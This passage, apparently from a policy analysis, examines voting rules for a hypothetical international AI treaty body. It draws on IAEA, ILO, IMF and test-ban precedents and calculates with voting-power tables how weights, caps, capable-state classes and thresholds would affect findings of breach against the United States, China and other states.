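Equal votes have not led the Board to make findings against nuclear-armed states either. Besides Iran and Syria, its findings have concerned Iraq, Romania, North Korea and Libya, none of which had a known nuclear weapon at the time. Nuclear-armed states have avoided findings mainly because they have few obligations to breach, not because of the voting rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five permanent members keep their weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily, while India and Pakistan never joined. An AI treaty that applied the same limits to everyone would remove this protection, but capable states could try to recover it through exemptions even if they failed to get favourable voting rules.

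Allies matter under equal voting too. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed enrichment and plutonium experiments that it had failed to declare. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding. Leniency was defensible because the quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated, but a state with fewer allies might not have received it.

### Who benefits from weighted votes

The broader evidence on unequal voting is about money. Paula Druschke and Gastón Nievas assembled data on the finances and voting power of major international organisations since 1920. *The Global Democratic Deficit*, a summary published by the World Inequality Database in March 2026, gives their main results. Rich economies together have around 70% of the votes in the IMF. Relative to the size of their economies, rich countries pay 26 times less per vote than poorer ones.

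Druschke and Nievas also found that loans tend to go to countries aligned with the leading shareholders. Countries geopolitically aligned with the G7 receive about 70% of World Bank lending and have 52% of the developing world's population. At the IMF, aligned countries receive 67% of the loans but have 6% of the population. The two groups of aligned countries evidently differ, so the World Bank and IMF percentages are not comparable. The United Nations, where votes are more equal, does not show the pattern.

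This makes it plausible that weighted votes would help the allies of strong states as well as the strong states themselves. But the study examined lending and contributions, not findings of breach. Lenders can divide money among their friends a little at a time, while a finding either passes or fails. The pattern could also have causes other than the votes. Countries may align with the G7 because they need loans, and the UN does a different job from a bank. The link between voting power and favouritism is suggestive, but it is not an estimate of how often an AI treaty body would let an ally off.

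### What a finding against a great power can achieve

Supporters of unequal votes can accept that the rules shield strong states and still argue that little is lost, because a finding against a great power may change nothing. The American response to the Nicaragua judgment supports this argument. The US delegate told the UN Security Council that the Court had no jurisdiction, and mentioned that President Reagan had signed a law on 18 October 1986 authorising new aid to the rebels. Reagan signed it almost four months after the judgment and ten days before the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. That resolution would hardly have persuaded him to reverse his decision. The General Assembly's votes for Ukraine did not make Russia withdraw either.

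Another part of the reply is that a finding may do harm even if it cannot be enforced. The UN's founders gave the great powers a veto partly to keep the organisation from committing itself to enforcement against a state it could coerce only by starting a major war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the same danger would arise if an AI treaty body ordered one of them to shut down a data centre and the other tried to enforce the order.

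Equal voting may also drive a strong state out. In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations adopted a report rejecting Japan's case for its occupation of Manchuria. Forty-two states voted for it and only Japan voted against, though Japan's vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the League a month later and kept Manchuria until 1945. The United States reacted similarly but more mildly when the International Court decided in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's case. The United States stopped taking part in the proceedings and in October 1985 announced that it would no longer accept the Court's general jurisdiction, but it stayed in the UN.

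If a leading AI state left a treaty over a finding of breach, the other members would lose their inspectors' access to that state when they had most reason to want it. They might also stop observing the limits themselves. On this view, a treaty that can investigate the United States and China but cannot formally condemn them is better than one that condemns them once and then collapses.

Great powers sometimes comply with judgements they cannot block. In the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States lifted its steel tariffs in December 2003 after losing a case that gave the EU a legal basis to retaliate against American exports. The EU was ready to do so, and Washington wanted to avoid the penalty. But a state that cannot veto a finding may still be able to disable the institution that makes it. The United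 States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body stopped working in 2019.

Protecting strong states from findings also creates problems for other members. Without a finding, states that want to impose sanctions have to justify them individually, and states that would rather keep trading have an excuse to do nothing. Many governments sanctioned Russia in 2022 without the Security Council's approval, so a finding is not essential, but one might have made it harder for others to stay out. Weaker members also need a reason to keep accepting findings against themselves. When the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2026, sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted. A country without allies that hold a veto could reasonably object that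 the rules bind it more tightly.

The reply therefore supports a veto over sanctions better than a veto over findings. A great power has most to fear from what follows a finding. In the Nicaragua case, the United States could block action by the Council but the judgment stood, and it remained in the UN on those terms. But it also reduced the Court's chances of judging it again, so a capable state might still refuse to join an AI treaty that let it block sanctions but not findings.

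## Do weights and lists outlast the balance of power behind them?

A state that joins an AI treaty in return for extra votes will want to keep them after it loses its lead in AI. Lock-in means that weights or privileged lists persist after the balance of power that justified them has changed. It is a separate problem from shielding, because weights that followed power perfectly would still shield the strongest state. An outdated list shields states that have fallen behind. Britain and France still have the vetoes they received in 1945, although Germany and Japan have long had larger economies.

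If a body that makes findings kept its original weights and lists, a state that had fallen behind in AI would keep a protection it could no longer bargain for, while a state that had caught up would lack that protection and have less reason to join or stay.

### The ILO's ten reserved seats

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, sets labour standards. Its Governing Body can open an inquiry into a member accused of breaking a labour convention. Ten of the 28 government seats are reserved for the "Members of chief industrial importance": Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. The other 18 are elected. Every full member has one vote, so the ten states' privilege is a guaranteed seat, much like the one advanced states get on the IAEA's Board.

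In 1986 the ILO's members adopted an amendment that would abolish the reserved seats. It takes effect only when two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including five of the ten that hold those seats. By August 2021, 116 of the 187 members had ratified it, nine short of two-thirds, according to PTV News' *Bello pushes ratification of amendments to ILO charter*. Of the ten, only India and Italy had done so. The amendment was still not in force in spring 2026.

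More ratifications from ordinary members cannot solve this. Even if all 177 of them and four of the ten ratified, the other six would keep everyone's reserved seats in place. The rule was even stricter when the ILO adopted it in 1945. An amendment then needed five of the eight states on the list, so four could block it. The list later grew to ten, but the number required stayed at five.

The ten do not refuse every amendment. A 1997 amendment, which lets the ILO abolish obsolete conventions, also needed acceptance by five of the ten. At one early count, six of the ten were among its first 73 acceptances, according to ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1997). This time the ordinary members were slow to accept, and the amendment took effect in 2015. The obvious difference is that this amendment let the ten keep their seats.

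Pressure on the reserved seats has also eased. Louis (2019) explains in *Who Decides?* that a 1995 reform adopted most of the 1986 package, including a better regional balance, but did not abolish the reserved seats. Developing countries gained places anyway. The African group is now one of the few still demanding change. It wants the reserved seats abolished or some of them given to African states.

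The list last changed in 1983, yet all ten states on it are still among the eleven or so largest economies at market exchange rates. The stronger complaint is about having a privileged class at all, since no African state has ever belonged to it.

The ten states on the list have votes on the Governing Body, which decides whether they stay on the list. According to ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), the Governing Body decided in spring 2026 to determine the list afresh and scheduled the decision for that November. It also asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts. Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) reports that the November session re-elected the Director-General but gives no result for the list.

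A reserved seat does not guarantee influence, however. Louis found that Russia and China were never as influential in the ILO as the other permanent members, partly because the employers' and workers' groups kept Russian and Chinese representatives in junior positions. But delegates who stay for many years learn the procedures and get to know the staff, and newcomers cannot easily match that knowledge. A reserved seat can therefore give a state advantages that would last for some time after it lost the seat.

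### India's challenge to the first list

The first list of chief industrial states caused a dispute within days. The Treaty of Versailles gave governments 12 of the 24 seats on the ILO's Governing Body and reserved eight of those for the chief industrial states, as set out in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation*. A committee in London chose the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. India, then a British colony but a separate ILO member, objected.

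According to Gidney's *The Development Dichotomy*, the committee used seven criteria. Four were total industrial workers, horsepower, railways and merchant shipping. The other three were industrial workers and horsepower relative to population, and railways relative to land area. The leading state on each criterion scored 100, the others scored in proportion, and three of the totals counted double.

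India's rank depended heavily on the type of measure. In a later table of 18 states that left out the United States, India came fourth on the sum of the four totals but seventeenth on the three relative measures. It came eighth on the combined scores, with 252 points to Switzerland's 214, and eleventh when ranks were added up instead of scores.

The committee had not really used its criteria. Its British member admitted that reliable figures had been too hard to collect before the ILO's first conference, so the committee had picked the states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". When the United States did not join, the Governing Body gave its seat to Denmark, which scored 119.

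Other governments also attacked whatever measure hurt them. Poland, with little access to the sea, wanted to drop shipping as a criterion. Switzerland argued that relative development mattered more than total output. India wanted to count farm workers, which would have raised its industrial workforce from 8 million to nearly 38 million. The statistician Corrado Gini drew up new criteria, including migration and foreign trade, but a committee found the data too hard to collect and kept the old criteria for the time being.

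The Council of the League of Nations settled the matter in September 1922 by giving seats to India and Canada and removing Denmark and Switzerland. Britain supported India, whose delegation a British minister had appointed. The French representative conceded that an ordinary person would think India a greater industrial state than Sweden. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sat on the Council and already held reserved seats, so they helped decide which other states would get them.

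The dispute shows that a list can change quickly when a body above the organisation can overrule it. It also shows why statistics alone would not settle who counts as AI-capable. Total computing power favours the United States and China, while computing power per person would favour small, rich states with large data centres.

### IMF quotas after 2010

The IMF has to review its quotas at least every five years, so its weights should be easier to update than the ILO's list. In 2010 its members agreed to move more than six percentage points of quota to emerging economies. The increases could not take effect until a related amendment on the Executive Board did, and that amendment needed American support. The US Congress did not approve the package until December 2015, and the amendment came into force on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF.

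The United States gave up very little under the reform and kept its veto over major decisions. European countries lost more, but the delay came from the US Congress, where many members disliked committing money to the Fund. A legislature can therefore cause lock-in even when its objections have nothing to do with protecting the state's privileges.

There has been no realignment since. The next review to change quotas, completed in 2023, raised every member's quota by 50% and left the shares unchanged. The increase was slow to take effect. Members originally had until November 2024 to consent. In April 2026 the Fund's Managing Director still hoped Congress would approve it that year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). By August 2026 the Executive Board had moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, as Yaregal (2026)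 reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*.

Emerging and developing economies have 60% of world output but only 40% of IMF votes, according to Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. The 60% figure matches estimates that adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, their share of output is only a little over 40%, and most of the gap disappears. China is more clearly underrepresented, with 6% of the votes and about 17% of world output even at market rates.

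The IMF has published new data for its quota formula every year since 2019, so the members know how far the shares have drifted. But the formula only guides negotiations. In 2023 the governors asked for possible approaches to realignment by June 2025, including a new formula, but the IMF (2026) produced a set of general principles in April 2026. Under these principles, shares should better reflect the world economy, but each review should avoid "excessive change". The members disagree about whether the present formula, from 2008, is still adequate. The current review is due to end in 2028.

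Petróczy suggests changing the majority required for a decision instead of the weights, because weights are hard to change. This would probably be no easier in the IMF, since the Articles also set the majorities and the United States can block an amendment.

### The test-ban treaty's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter list than either. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them has a veto over the whole treaty. The drafters chose states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list does not govern votes on findings.

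The treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty's full inspection system cannot operate without these nine.

The list no longer matches its own test for inclusion. Colombia is on it because of one small research reactor, while the United Arab Emirates, which now runs four large power reactors, is not. The parties cannot easily correct this, because the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force. An AI treaty that named its capable states and required all of them to ratify could have the same problem.

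### Weights and seats that change every year

The EU avoids much of this by updating the population figures for its double majority every year. No national parliament has to ratify the new numbers, and a state whose population falls cannot keep its old share. Under the earlier system of negotiated votes, Germany kept the same ten votes as France even after it gained about 16 million people through reunification in 1990. But population is unusually suitable for automatic updates because it changes slowly and governments already count it for other purposes.

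The IAEA's Board designates the most advanced nuclear states every year, so it can change its choices without an amendment. In 1977 it replaced South Africa with Egypt as the designated member for Africa. South Africa was well ahead of Egypt in nuclear technology, but most governments objected to apartheid. South Africa returned to the seat in 1995, after apartheid had ended. A yearly decision prevents lock-in, but it also lets a majority remove a state for reasons unrelated to the official test of nuclear advancement. Even though many people would approve of the reason in this case, American or Chinese negotiators would notice the precedent.

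### How quickly an AI list would go out of date

A comparison of two recent years gives some idea. Suppose a treaty defined capable states as those that had produced at least three notable AI models in the previous year. The 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index covers 2023, and the 2026 edition covers 2025:

| | Notable models, 2023 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 50 |
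| China | 15 | 30 |
| France | 8 | 1 |
| Germany | 5 | not listed |
| Canada | 4 | 1 |
| Israel | 4 | not listed |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 1 |
| Singapore | 3 | not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | not listed |
| South Korea | not listed | 5 |

Drafters using the first column would have named nine states. Two years later, seven of the nine had one notable model or none, and the list would have left out South Korea. If a finding needed a majority of the class, those seven could block it without the United States or China. A 2026 list would name only three states, any two of which could block a finding.

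Some of this movement is noise, because the counts are small and researchers choose the models by hand. The United States and China had the most computing power in both years, so measures of computing power give a steadier list at the top, though the smaller shares could change quickly.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled about every nine months since 2019. If the world's total computing power grew at that rate, it would be 16 times as large after three years and about 100 times as large after five. A state that started with 10% of the total and added nothing would have 0.6% after three years and 0.1% after five. Under an IMF-style review every five years, it could keep its 10% of the votes for most of that time.

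A fixed threshold becomes too low over time, as more and more states pass it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that number as technology improves. A treaty could instead set the threshold as a share of the world total, such as 2%, which would keep the number of states above it small without repeated revision.

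The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, makes capability even harder to define. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models on average. A state with enough chips could run a model nearly as good as the best within months, without having trained one. If the treaty counted states that can *use* advanced AI, the list might be out of date before the parties had ratified it. A list of states that can *train* it would last longer, but would leave out some states able to do serious harm.

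### Votes as a reward for building

Weighting votes by computing power also gives states a reason to build more of what the treaty may be trying to limit. On the shares given earlier, China has about 10% of the world's computing power and the United States 72%. If China doubled its stock and no other state built more, China's share of the votes would rise to 18% and the American share would fall to 65%. The United States could restore its share only by building more. If every state doubled its stock, the vote shares would not change, but inspectors would have twice as many chips to monitor.

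Complying would reduce a state's voting weight. If a finding required the United States to shut down half its chips, it would bear the cost of the shutdown and its share of the votes would also fall from 72% to 56%. The Montreal Protocol's old vote by consumption had the same flaw, since a country that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals faster than others lost voting weight.

Drafters could remove the incentive by fixing the weights at a date before the negotiations began. But this would lock China into a small share of the votes for as long as the agreement lasted, which it would probably find unacceptable. Drafters could instead count chips only up to each state's permitted limit, so that illegal chips earn no votes. The parties would then fight even harder over the limits, because each limit would also set a state's voting weight.

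It is uncertain how strong this incentive would be. Governments and companies already have far better reasons to build data centres than gaining a few percentage points of the vote in a treaty body. The incentive would matter most near a threshold, where one more site could move a state into the privileged class. A list therefore gives the United States and China less reason to build than proportional weights do, but it gives more reason to a state just below the threshold.

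The measure could also do some good if the treaty counted only chips that a state had declared and inspectors had verified, because a secret data centre would then earn no votes. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips. If China left those chips out of its declaration, its share would fall from 10% to about 7%.

Three more percentage points of the vote is a rather weak incentive to declare smuggled chips. It would rarely change a result in a body where the United States held more than half the votes, and declaring the chips would help American officials trace the smugglers. A state planning a prohibited training run would give up some votes to keep it secret. Declarations would be more attractive if they also brought an amnesty for past smuggling or access to new chips.

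States would also exaggerate if a higher chip count brought only benefits. They might declare obsolete chips or count the same ones in two places. Gidney points out that World Trade Organization members are tempted to understate instead, because they declare for themselves whether they are developing countries, and that status brings longer deadlines and other concessions. Large economies therefore keep claiming it. An AI treaty could balance the two temptations by using one declaration to set both votes and duties. A state that claimed more chips would get more votes, but it would also pay more and admit more inspectors.

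### Who would control the revisions?

Each way of revising weights or lists gives power to somebody:

| Method | Existing example | Who controls changes | Main danger in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Test-ban treaty | States whose ratification an amendment needs | Former leaders keep their privileges |
| Automatic formula | EU population count | Those who write the formula and supply the data | States build or misreport to gain votes |
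| Periodic review | IMF quotas | Members with enough votes to block a change | Old weights survive each failed review |
| Designation | IAEA Board | Members already on the body | Members choose friends and exclude rivals |

Under an automatic formula, which looks like the most neutral option, the accused state would often supply the data that determined its own votes. Governments can check a population figure against a census, but they could confirm a count of AI chips only through inspections, company records and chip sales. American companies make and own most of those chips, so China would want inspectors to collect the data independently.

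Independent experts could designate the capable states instead. They could consider things that no formula measures well, such as control of chip production or the ability to train a new kind of model. But somebody has to appoint them, and Gini's experience suggests that governments may reject expert criteria even when they think those criteria are better than the existing ones. A panel would be more independent if its decision took effect unless a large majority of member states, including states outside the privileged class, voted to reject it.

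The default when members fail to agree may matter more than who proposes the change. In the IMF and the ILO, the old weights or seats continue, so the states that benefit from them can wait. An AI treaty could instead return members to equal votes after two or three years unless they renewed the privileges. The privileged states would then have to seek agreement, and a state that had overtaken them could ask for its own place in return for supporting renewal.

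Capable states would probably object to a renewal requirement more than to any voting formula. A government that joined because it had a blocking vote would know that the other members could let that vote lapse, perhaps just as inspectors were preparing a case against it. One compromise would be to keep the old rule for cases already under way and for a fixed period after a failed renewal. States would then be less likely to lose their protection suddenly, but a state under suspicion would also have more time with votes it might no longer be able to justify.

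## What would each rule do in a body of AI powers?

No AI body makes findings yet, so the examples below apply the rules to two invented bodies. The first has 12 members, whose votes depend on their computing power. The second has 15 members, five of them capable states.

The results are illustrative. Unless stated otherwise, the accused state votes no, every other state is equally likely to vote yes or no, and nobody abstains. Each percentage is the share of the other states' possible vote combinations in which a finding passes. As a baseline, if the 12 states had one vote each, a finding would need seven votes and would pass in 562 of 2,048 combinations, or 27.4%, whichever state was accused.

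### Votes in proportion to computing power

Suppose the United States has 75 votes, China has 15, and ten other states have one each. The American and Chinese weights follow the shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Splitting the rest equally is a simplification, though even Germany, Japan and France had only marginal roles in Epoch AI's data from May 2025.

A finding takes 51 votes, so the United States decides every case alone. No finding against it can pass, because the other 11 states have only 25 votes. China's 15 votes have no more effect than a small state's single vote, since neither can change a result. A two-thirds threshold would make no difference, because the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes. With a threshold of 80, it would need the support of China or five small states to make a finding, but it could still block any finding alone.

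If the accused state lost its votes in this body, the United States and China would each decide alone whether the other, its main rival, was in breach. With the United States excluded, a majority of the remaining 25 votes is 13, and China has 15.

That result also depends on the data. On Epoch AI's newer shares, the United States has 72 votes, China has 10, and the ten others have 1.8 each if they split the rest equally. With the United States excluded, China would now need three other states to make the finding, and any eight of the others could make it without China. The choice of year would also matter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share at about 40% at the start of 2022, though it warns that patchy data may have caused the apparent rise.

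### Square-root votes and a count of states

Taking the square root of each weight narrows the gaps, though Penrose's argument about citizens does not apply to chips.

The United States has 8.66 votes (the square root of 75), China has 3.87 (the square root of 15), and the ten small states still have one each. The total is 22.53, so the United States has 38.4% of the votes, China 17.2%, and each small state 4.4%. A finding needs more than 11.27 votes, half the total.

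A finding against either of the two largest states needs the other's vote, but the United States can find the additional votes far more easily than China can. To find the United States in breach, China and at least eight of the ten small states must vote yes. The small states cannot do it by themselves because they have only ten votes. China votes yes in half of the divisions, and at least eight small states vote yes in 56 of 1,024, so the finding passes in 2.7% of divisions. To find China in breach, the United States and at least three small states must vote yes, which happens in 47.3% of divisions.

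With the newer shares, the ten small states together have 53.5% of the square-root votes. They could then find either of the two in breach without the other's vote, but only if all ten agreed.

A double majority adds a second count, in which the finding must also have the support of seven of the 12 states:

| Rule | Against the United States | Against China | Against a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
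| One state one vote | 27.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Proportional votes | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Proportional votes and seven states | 0% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Square-root votes | 2.7% | 47.3% | 48.2% |
| Square-root votes and seven states | 2.7% | 18.8% | 19.3% |

The second count stops the United States from making findings alone, since it now needs six other states. This benefits China and the small states, but it doesn't help them find the United States in breach, because a second test can only defeat findings. Under square-root votes, the second count has no effect when the United States is accused, since China and eight small states already make nine.

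The double majority would somewhat reduce the United States' ability to accuse others without weakening its own protection. American negotiators could offer this rule as a concession to small states while giving up very little of what they are likely to care about most.

### Capping the largest vote

A cap on any one state's votes deals with the problem more directly. Intelsat's rules capped a governor's share of the votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other governors, according to the text that JAXA, Japan's space agency, publishes. In the body of 12, such a cap would take 35 votes from the United States and give about 3.2 to each of the other 11 states.

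The next table shows the results for several caps, all with the same method of sharing. The second column is the American share of power on the Banzhaf index.

| Cap | US share of power | States needed for a finding against the US | Passes against the US | Passes against China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Impossible | 0% | 50.0% |
| 49% | 98.9% | China and all ten others | 0.05% | about 50% |
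| 40% | 69.9% | China and eight others | 2.7% | 47.3% |
| 30% | 45.2% | China and seven others, or all ten without China | 8.6% | 41.5% |
| 25% | 27.8% | China and six others, or all ten without China | 18.9% | 31.2% |

A 40% cap would cut the United States' share of the votes from 75% to 40% but leave it with about 70% of the power. The same groups of states could pass a finding as under square-root votes. The ten small states could outvote the United States and China together only if the cap were below 31%.

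It also matters who receives the excess votes. If they went to the other states in proportion to the votes they already had, China's share would rise to 36% and each small state would have only 2.4%. China and six small states could then find the United States in breach, and such a finding would pass in 18.8% of divisions instead of 2.7%. Findings against China would pass in 31.2% instead of 47.3%. A dispute over this apparently minor clause could therefore matter as much as the dispute over the cap.

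Intelsat combined its cap with a two-thirds threshold, which the governors could bypass if all but three agreed. In a body of 12, the bypass takes nine states. It is the only way to find the United States in breach, because the other members have only 60% of the votes. Findings against the United States pass in 3.3% of divisions, compared with 9.1% for China and 25.5% for a small state. China would gain much more from the two-thirds threshold than from the cap, while the small states would remain fairly exposed.

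Drafters cannot judge a cap by vote shares alone. Leech suggests first deciding how much power each member should have, then adjusting the votes until the Banzhaf index matches. When he did this for the IMF's Board of Governors in 1999, the United States needed 14.1% of the votes to have 17.55% of the power over ordinary decisions. For decisions that required an 85% majority, it needed 69.8% of the votes for the same share of power. Changing the votes can even have the opposite of the intended effect. Petróczy mentions an amendment to the IMF's rules under which 38 countries would have had a smaller share of the votes but more power.

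A cap would have two disadvantages for the United States. It could no longer make findings alone, and under a 40% cap it would need at least three small states to act against China. Other states could also, in principle, find the United States in breach. At 40%, the first disadvantage is modest and the second is nearly theoretical. At 25%, both are substantial, and a state with three-quarters of the world's computing power is unlikely to agree to them.

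### Five capable states among fifteen

Suppose a body has 15 members with one vote each, and five of them are capable states. Under a concurrent majority, a finding needs eight of the 15 votes, including those of three of the five capable states.

The 15 members can vote in 32,768 ways. The winning ones are easy to count by the number of capable states that vote yes:

| Capable states voting yes | Ways to choose them | Yes votes needed from the other ten | Ways to get them | Winning divisions |
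|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | At least 5 | 638 | 6,380 |
| 4 | 5 | At least 4 | 848 | 4,240 |
| 5 | 1 | At least 3 | 968 | 968 |

The total is 11,588, so the body's power to act is 35.4%, compared with 50% if eight votes were enough. The same method works when a capable state is accused and votes no. At least three of the other four capable states must then vote yes, which gives 4 × 638 + 848 = 3,400 winning divisions out of 16,384.

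| | Eight of 15 | Eight of 15, with three of five capable states |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the body to act | 50.0% | 35.4% |
| Capable state's power to prevent | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Capable state's power to initiate | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Finding passes against a capable state | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Finding passes against another state | 39.5% | 30.1% |

The class requirement nearly doubles a capable state's power to prevent findings but hardly changes its power to initiate them. It also gives the ten other states some protection, because it makes the whole body less able to act. Capable states gain more protection, but a capable state that suspects another of cheating will find its own accusation harder to pass. The requirement protects the United States against findings, but it gives China the same protection.

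Strong evidence would raise all these percentages but would not remove the difference. If each state other than the accused had an 80% chance of voting yes, a finding would pass 98.8% of the time under equal votes alone. With the class requirement, it would pass 81.6% of the time against a capable state and 93.7% against another state. A case against a capable state would therefore be about three times as likely to fail as one against another state.

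### The size of the class

In a small class, adding or removing one state can change the results a lot. The table varies the number of capable states and keeps the general requirement at eight votes out of 15. If the treaty excludes the accused state from the vote, a finding needs a majority of the other 14 members, which is still eight, and a majority of the remaining capable states.

| Capable states | Allies the accused needs to block, if it votes | Capable states needed to block, if it is excluded | Passes if it votes | Passes if it is excluded |
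|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 9.1% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 27.6% | 27.6% |

"Allies" here means other capable states that vote no. A larger class generally protects its members less, but adding a fourth state to a class of three makes findings against capable states harder. The required majority rises from two to three, so all three of the accused state's peers would have to support the finding.

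Excluding the accused state from the vote makes a finding of breach easier only when the class of capable states has an even number of members. In a class of four, exclusion lowers the requirement from three votes to two. In a class of five, a finding takes three votes either way, because a majority of the remaining four is also three. A treaty with an odd number of capable states could therefore exclude the accused state as a sign of fairness without making it any easier to find in breach.

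The class of two is the most extreme case. If the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose excluded the accused member, its rival would decide the case alone. In the body of 15, the rival would decide the class vote alone but would still need votes from seven of the other 13 states. This safeguard is useful, but it might not reassure a government with few allies among the 13.

In a class of three capable states, two can always combine against the third. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar danger in its proposal for AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that would enforce internationally agreed rules. The rules would expire unless the approving states renewed them. If three major states were the approvers and renewal took a majority, two could refuse to renew them until the third met their demands. A class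 of three has the same weakness when two members share an interest in accusing the third.

A class of five is probably the smallest that avoids the worst of these problems. A class of nine would do better on these figures, but it would have to include states far behind the United States and China, and those two might then see little value in belonging.

### Asking for fewer capable votes

Drafters could keep the class of five but require two capable votes instead of three. Findings would then pass in 34.9% of divisions against a capable state and 38.1% against another state. The change would remove most of the gap between the two, and both figures would be close to the 39.5% that equal votes give without a class requirement.

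Under the lower requirement, the ten other states still could not make a finding without the support of at least two capable states. This preserves much of the enforcement argument for special votes, because every finding would have the backing of states with real leverage over AI.

Under the lower requirement, a capable state would need three allies instead of two to block a finding, and its power to prevent would fall from 0.41 to 0.26. But its power to initiate would rise slightly, from 0.226 to 0.232, and the body's power to act would recover to 47.1%. A capable state that worries more about a rival's secret training run than about false accusations should prefer the lower requirement.

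Replacing the approval rule with an objection rule would change nothing here unless some states abstained, because a class of five cannot tie.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects major states to resist any arrangement in which others can outvote them. Without enough votes to block a rule alone, a leading state might face a majority that slowed down its preferred chips or forced it to share its technology. (If *k* of *n* votes pass a rule, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than the paper gives.)

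The paper also suggests why a state might accept losing its power to block decisions. A large majority that can restrain any one state can stop it from gaining too much power, and governments may value this if they cannot tell which state will need restraining. This argument is reasonable for Japan or South Korea but weaker for the United States and China, which already have good reason to expect accusations. Still, each might accept some risk to itself if it thought the other was more likely to cheat.

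### Reliable allies and rivals

The assumption that states vote independently is least convincing for allies. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extended the Banzhaf measure to teams and to members that lean towards one side. For a body of 15 states, it is enough to fix the likely votes before calculating voting power.

Here the accused state is again one of five capable states:

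| Votes fixed in advance | Eight of 15 | With three of five capable states | With two of five capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused votes no | 39.5% | 20.8% | 34.9% |
| Accused votes no, one capable rival votes yes | 50.0% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Accused and one capable ally vote no | 29.1% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Accused and two capable allies vote no | 19.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Accused and three capable allies vote no | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |

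When a finding needs votes from three capable states, two reliable allies from that class completely protect a capable state. An ally outside the class helps much less, lowering the figure from 20.8% to 17.2%, while a capable ally lowers it to 7.8%.

Weaker states would therefore have good reason to ally with a capable state. For an accused state outside the class, one capable ally reduces the chance of a finding from 30.1% to 17.2%, and two reduce it to 6.3%. A capable state could offer this protection in exchange for access to a market or a military base, even if it never expected to be accused itself.

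Suppose the five capable states are the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are the states in the table of AI capabilities near the beginning, without Taiwan. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are all American allies, and any two of them could block a finding against the United States by voting no. China would need two of the other four capable states to vote no. If all four voted against China, a finding would need votes from only four of the ten remaining members and would pass in 82.8% of the possible divisions among those ten.

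The rule treats the United States and China identically, so the difference comes entirely from which states are on the list. China would presumably demand that the list include more AI-capable states that are not American allies. Allies do not always vote together, and Japan might support a well-documented finding against the United States. But negotiators would know that the United States needed only two supporters and that China would find it hard to get as many.

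Three capable states could also agree to always vote as a bloc. They would then control the class majority and could stop every finding, whereas each one voting separately could stop 41% of the findings that would otherwise pass. But their total influence, on the absolute Banzhaf measure, would fall from 0.88 to 0.81. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains how this can happen. When the states vote separately, one of them often has the deciding vote because the other two disagree, and those cases disappear once they have promised to vote together.

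Rivalry can be as disruptive as friendship. In the examples in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems* (2023), two members that refuse to join the same coalition both lose power, while the others lose less or nothing. If the United States and China always voted on opposite sides, findings against a third capable state would fall from 20.8% to 15.6%, while findings against states outside the class would fall only from 30.1% to 28.1%.

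If the class had only two members, the United States and China, they could not agree on a finding against anyone in these conditions, so the 13 other members would be immune too.

### An easier vote for findings than for sanctions

A treaty can let a simple majority find a state in breach but require a larger majority to punish it, as the IMF does for suspending or expelling members. The IAEA likewise requires two-thirds of the states voting in its General Conference to suspend a member's rights.

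These are the main options for the body of 15:

| Votes needed | Passes against a capable state | Passes against another state |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of 15 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Eight of 15, with two of five capable states | 34.9% | 38.1% |
| Eight of 15, with three of five capable states | 20.8% | 30.1% |
| Ten of 15 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Ten of 15, with three of five capable states | 6.7% | 8.3% |

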